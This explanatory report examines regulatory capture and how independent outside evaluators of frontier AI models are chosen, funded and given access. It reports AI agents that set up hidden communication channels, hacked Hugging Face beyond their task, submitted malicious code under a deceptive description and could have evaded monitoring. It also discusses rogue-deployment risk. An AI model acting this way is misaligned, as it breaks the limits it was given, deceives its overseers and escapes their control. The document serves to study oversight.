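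The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also grew out of a body that relied on companies' consent. The government created it in 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The institute had also recruited from industry. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had previously run a research team at OpenAI.

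These institutes could treat such recruits as the SEC might treat its accountants, and bar them from evaluating their old employers' models for five years. If 12 of an institute's 100 evaluators came from one developer and 12 from another, 88 people could still evaluate each developer's models. The institute would lose more expertise under this rule if only a developer's 12 former employees understood how it trains its models. The institute could then let them explain the developer's methods to colleagues but have others draw the conclusions.

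A legal right of access would help the British and American bodies more than it would have helped New York's department, which missed problems in documents that were already public. Even with that right, they would depend partly on what the firms volunteered, as resident bank examiners do. The EU already has legal powers, but they are of little use unless it can hire people who can run the tests and understand the results, and those people can usually earn far more at a developer.

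### How AI companies influence policy

These bodies apply rules that AI companies have helped to shape. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American policy on general-purpose AI. They counted how many of the interviews mentioned each route of influence:

| Route of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
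|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes steering debate towards some risks and away from others, and supplying the standards and measurements that everyone then uses. A government that adopts a company's own test of dangerous capabilities may apply it honestly and still miss whatever the test leaves out, like an auditor who starts from management's model. The experts worried most that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

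The interviews show what informed people believe and where a researcher might look, but not how often companies use each route or how much policy changes as a result. The counts, fifteen mentions for agenda-setting and seven for status, don't measure how powerful each route is. Lobbying leaves public records and is easy to name, while an official who has absorbed a company's outlook may not notice, and the expert describing her may not either. People asked about capture are also likely to think of examples of it.

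Birhane, Angius and colleagues went further in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, counting 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture. The most common categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also mentions former policymakers who went on to work for or advise large AI companies. Many of these instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. Breaking a privacy law doesn't in itself steer regulation away from the public interest, and a policymaker's new job doesn't show that she did anything for the company beforehand.

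According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and her colleagues studied the public comments on the city's rules for Local Law 144 and found that industry lobbying had shaped which tools the law covers. Vendors wanted narrow definitions. Civil-society groups wanted to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and it stayed.

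This evidence meets part of the test, since it shows what the companies wanted and what they did to get it. It doesn't show that the department kept the wording because of them. "Substantially assist or replace" was already in the statute, and an agency with little money might have welcomed a law that covered fewer employers. Internal drafts and emails, unlike comments on a proposal, could show why the department kept the wording.

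One response to the risk of capture is to write fewer special rules for AI. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts apply to every industry. Judges know less about AI than developers do, but they hear from two opposed sides, as in the debate experiments, and a plaintiff can demand a company's documents. However, courts normally act after someone has been hurt. Fear of lawsuits also seems to have kept some New York employers from publishing their audits, so liability can reduce the information available before a case begins.

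### What the rules ask of AI auditors

Local Law 144 requires only that auditors have no stake in the outcome, but later proposals require more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its chapter on safety agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience in testing models, and be able to keep sensitive information secure.

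The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it gives the developer much influence over who counts as qualified, and the developer also appoints the evaluator. The code therefore addresses evaluators' competence more fully than their dependence on the developer.

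As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would at least let a client or regulator see who is doing this work and whether anyone has complained, which nobody could easily do in New York. California's SB 813, also as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm the model caused.

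That defence would make leniency more harmful. A careless approval in an ordinary audit misleads whoever reads it, but under SB 813 as first written, it could also have weakened an injured person's claim in court.

### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind SB 813 resembles a broader proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which Hadfield and Clark first put forward in 2019. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that standards written by industry leave choices about values to people voters can't remove. In their scheme, the government chooses the results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those results, and every company must buy the services of one. The private regulators compete, and the government audits them and sets rules to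 keep them honest.

Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to bring investment in new technology. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. They doubt that public agencies would build such tools. A private regulator could also obtain licences in several countries and spread its costs across them. Clark works for Anthropic, a developer that such regulators would oversee, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

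Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a private regulator that fails to deliver the results the government sets should lose its licence. This threat addresses the familiar objection that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, as plants in Gujarat and car owners in New York State apparently did with their inspectors. Those inspection systems mostly lacked such a safeguard. How well the threat works depends on how quickly bad results show up.

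A lenient private regulator of banks might let through two fraudulent transactions in every thousand, and a strict one might let through one. Over a million transactions, the government would see about 2,000 frauds instead of 1,000 and could act within weeks. But if five frontier developers each had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident every year under a lenient regulator and 0.5 percent under a strict one, the government would expect one accident every 20 years instead of every 40. It could not tell the two regulators apart in time to do anything useful.

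For rare disasters, then, the government would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead of their results. Government staff could plant flaws in a model and see which regulators found them. But designing such a test takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Under Local Law 144, New York City created a market for auditors and left an agency with little relevant knowledge to check their work. The law isn't a fair test of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, since the city neither licensed its auditors nor set a result for them to achieve. But their proposal would require more of the government than Local Law 144 did.

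*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours private governance partly because a single government regulator could be captured, and not only by AI companies. Teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies may see AI as a threat to their income and press the regulator to restrict it more than the public interest requires. Private regulators would spread that risk, because a group would have to influence several of them. But the group could also try to influence the government office that licenses them all.

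Stein and colleagues would divide the work by risk. Private firms would review a developer's management and security and run simple tests from outside the model, while public bodies would join in the tests where a mistake could do the most harm. Public staff would learn enough from those tests to recheck the auditors' other work. Stein and colleagues also suggest that someone other than the developer choose private auditors from a pool, so that the developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. They would fund public bodies partly through industry fees. A government that did this would need to keep any one developer from becoming as important to the budget as Washington Mutual was to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which is difficult in an industry with so few large companies.

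## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Few governments can yet test a frontier model themselves, so most outside testing happens at a developer's invitation. The invited evaluators often understand AI models about as well as the developer's own staff do. But they have little time, see only what the developer shows them, and may not be invited back if the developer dislikes the result.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, is the best known of these third-party evaluators. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, so its record helps to separate the effect of taking the companies' money from the effect of needing access to their models.

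### A report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

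The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But a company could leave the project silently any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

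METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions.

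Evaluators are normally right to leave out claims they can't defend. But this becomes deference if they would have kept an equally doubtful claim that favoured the company. Suppose an evaluator has ten doubtful claims, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable, and drops only the unfavourable ones. The report still contains every solid finding, but it is more favourable to the company than the evidence justifies. An outsider could detect this only by reading the drafts.

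A company's right to leave silently can also mislead readers. If six companies join a project and two leave when the private findings look bad, readers see four companies with tolerable results and may take them for the whole industry. Even if no company leaves, the evaluator has a reason not to provoke one that might. An evaluator that studies four developers would lose a quarter of its subject if one left, a much larger loss than one client is to an accounting firm with a hundred.

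Avoiding comparisons also has drawbacks. A regulator would want to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards, and each company would have more reason to improve if it might come last in a published ranking.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found and the conditions they worked under. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

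The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary.

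The researchers acknowledge that their report improved a great deal because OpenAI was willing to have them back. The improvement also shows how much the first version would have depended on which transcripts OpenAI chose. OpenAI could have chosen poorly without meaning to mislead anyone, since its own staff were still trying to understand what had happened.

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore describe the agents' misconduct in detail without judging whether OpenAI had been careless.

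They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a pattern. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but a state that sues can demand documents on questions that an invited evaluator has agreed not to examine.

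OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the period that nearly all the transcripts came from.) Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the dates didn't conceal this because OpenAI had disclosed both facts at a security conference. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the transcripts supported this.

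#### Redactions, edits and future invitations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the main model involved. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

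OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They write that this concern affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

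METR accepted no payment for this work, although OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. The researchers' worry therefore had little to do with money and was closer to that of the New York Fed examiner who feared that pressing Goldman Sachs might make the bank less forthcoming.

They were also cautious partly for the public's sake, since the public learns more if developers keep inviting evaluators. Suppose a blunt report reveals ten problems at one developer and nobody invites the evaluator again that year, while gentler reports would reveal eight problems at each of four developers. The public would learn about 32 problems instead of ten. If the gentler reports revealed only two problems at each developer, the public would learn about only eight. Nobody knows how many extra invitations gentler reports bring, so an evaluator could easily overestimate the benefit.

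The researchers' statement is good evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator who isn't paid. It doesn't show that they misjudged anything, because softer wording may also be more accurate. Comparing the private report with the published one would show how much changed, and whether the changes mostly favoured OpenAI.

#### Reading transcripts with the developer's own model

The three researchers had far more material than they could read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A transcript of just one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

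The researchers therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR admits that its researchers had to defer to these AI assistants "to a substantial extent". The assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that the researchers took some time to notice.

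In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. The assistant that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked another assistant to check, it replied that the first assistant might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific case of this.

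The researchers lacked time rather than understanding. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' mistakes. They had good reason to use the model, because they could not have examined so much material in six days without it, but they say using it made them less confident in their conclusions. A model from another company would also have made mistakes, but it would have had no connection to the agents it was judging.

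### Reviews that start from the developer's argument

Other evaluators have had even less time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological risks, had four business days for one review. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI models, describes 20 business days as often necessary. Four days is enough to check whether a developer's argument is consistent, but hardly enough to run new experiments to see whether it is true.

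Much of METR's work at Anthropic is also reviewing what the company has written, such as particular chapters of the reports it publishes on the risks of its models. METR could therefore miss whatever the company left out, as auditors can when they start from management's estimate.

METR has had some protection against this. For a review in 2025, METR received the unredacted risk report, interviews with key employees, and a draft critique by an Anthropic team that tests such arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists similar material, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report. The internal critique may be the most useful of this material because it gave METR something like the second adviser in the debate experiments, although its writers still worked for Anthropic.

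METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk of sabotage in 2025. Because METR had access to much more than the public report, its agreement is better evidence that the company was right than it would otherwise have been. METR has also disagreed with developers in other reviews. If it had agreed every time, readers would have had no way to tell whether its approval depended on the evidence.

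### Evaluators who work inside developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, who are third parties working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but Reuters points out that the one-page text doesn't say how evaluators should work. So the companies were free to negotiate their own terms.

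Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a developer's systems and what the developer understands. It thinks evaluators need independence and expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. It describes an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally.

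Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September, with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the details were still open then. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms of these agreements on his blog, thezvi.

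| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Who pays | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Trying to make models misbehave, assessing alignment, testing safeguards | Investment planned over five years | "Comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September | Anthropic | Undecided in September; more limited than METR's in October |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Began in October 2026 | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
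| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | — | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind; a review of monitoring still under discussion | — | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behaviour | METR | — |
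| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | — | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | — | The internal workings of models | — | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

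METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest, because METR can examine the behaviour of the company as well as its models. At OpenAI, as thezvi notes, none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the agreed scope is narrower, according to a footnote to OpenAI's announcement.

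These differences reflect what each developer was willing to give. They can't come from METR's expertise, since METR negotiated both sets of terms within about a month. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the terms may improve. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and approves of the choice of evaluators, but he considers the access far short of what Altman promised.

#### Earning the right to publish

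Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and SecureBio was in the lowest.

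Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once its current review is over. It makes sense for a company to start cautiously, since a new evaluator might leak secrets or misunderstand what it sees. But SecureBio is writing its review knowing that the company under review will decide whether to expand its role. That might encourage thorough work, as the hope of an industry job apparently did for some SEC lawyers, or it might encourage leniency. A published rule for moving up a tier, or a decision by someone other than Anthropic, would reduce the risk of leniency.

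*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic compared the researchers to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily contact with the company, but a bank can't send its examiners away.

### Payment and other business

More than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September asking for embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

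- no frontier AI company owns or governs it;
- it has no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It had already formed a joint business group with Anthropic, in which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to train on Claude models. The companies also planned to develop products together for industries such as finance and health care. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called the company's largest deployment so far.

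Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. That would change who pays for the evaluation, but Accenture would still have other business with Anthropic, including helping to sell its products. Like the New York garages that wanted repair work, Accenture may care more about that other business than about the evaluation.

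Accenture also has a reason to be strict. It recommends Claude to banks and hospitals, and a fault it missed could damage its reputation with them. This gives it an incentive to catch faults that clients would notice. The incentive is weaker for a danger inside Anthropic's laboratory, such as an agent that evades monitoring, because clients might never hear of it.

METR's *Updates* (2026) records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, enough for METR to work without fees from developers. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could lead to cultural capture even though METR takes no money from Anthropic. METR has disclosed personal ties, but the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure may not be enough. METR could also assign its reviews of a company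 to staff with no ties to that company.

thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if talks could resume, its owners would have a large financial stake in OpenAI's good opinion. Goodfire's work is also closer to consulting than to oversight, since it is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

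### Negotiations over what evaluators may say

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

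Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

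Anthropic's terms with METR a week later were consistent with both its reply and the sources' account, in which the company had asked for more and then backed down, perhaps because evaluators and the press objected. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge what they stood to gain from talking.

Developers legitimately worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. But information about how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous. If the developer alone decides whether secrecy or disclosure matters more, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion but leave the conclusion, so readers would have to take the evaluator's word for it.

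One person told Reuters about two further ideas for preventing leaks. The first is to have a developer's employees watch the evaluators work. That could discourage staff from speaking frankly, and METR has asked for private interviews. The second is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An organisation with few qualified people would then find it harder to compare developers, and might come to depend on one.

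Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an example of a compromise. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers may then count the refusal against the company, though they aren't told what the employee said.

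### Three dismissals

An evaluator's access also depends on whether the developer's staff feel free to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether the dismissals were justified is disputed.

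All three criticised OpenAI's November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the terms made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni wrote that colleagues had no good answer when asked why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

The three researchers' description of the agreements as limited matches the published terms, though people who have just lost their jobs may be harsh about their former employer. A company is entitled to act against staff who break its rules on confidential information, but even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help them more than general encouragement. Anthropic has told its employees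 to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which at least makes the company's wishes clear.

### Unwelcome findings that evaluators published

Several times in 2026, METR has published findings that embarrassed developers, which evaluators would seldom do if they simply deferred to them. In March it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. The report on four developers concluded that their agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale. The Hugging Face inquiry described hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company even though the agents recognised that this was outside their task.

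The terms of that inquiry also did not stop its members from speaking bluntly afterwards. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". METR's president also gave written testimony about it to the US Senate.

A review of OpenAI's monitoring system shows how critical evaluators can be and how much the public may miss. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

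OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, though they expected more transparency in future. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitoring system. A government body could read the full report without making those instructions public, and could confirm that the summary was fair and that the repairs worked.

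These publications make it hard to argue that METR generally sides with developers. But outsiders see only what was published, so they can't tell how often an evaluator softened or omitted a finding. METR's own disclosures suggest that it made minor concessions in its choice of claims, its tone and the redactions it accepted, but stood by its main conclusions. An evaluator with less money or a smaller reputation might have conceded more without disclosing it.

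One check would have two evaluators examine the same model, one with a guaranteed right to publish and one without. Evaluators could also be tested with planted flaws, as private regulators could. Either check would be closer to the backchecks in Gujarat than anything developers have agreed to. Both would require the developer's cooperation or a law that allowed them without it.

### Levels of assurance

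*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how much they can rely on an evaluation. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on what the company says. The highest level requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

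The Hugging Face inquiry belongs near the bottom of such a scale, however skilled the researchers were, because it lasted six days, covered questions agreed with OpenAI, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's arrangement with Anthropic should support stronger conclusions, because its staff have longer and can look for evidence themselves. It would still fall short of the highest level, because METR cannot see some information and has access by Anthropic's invitation.

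A scale like this measures how hard it would be to fool the auditor, but not how willing she is to report what she finds. Readers would therefore want to know an evaluation's assurance level and also who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could change the text.
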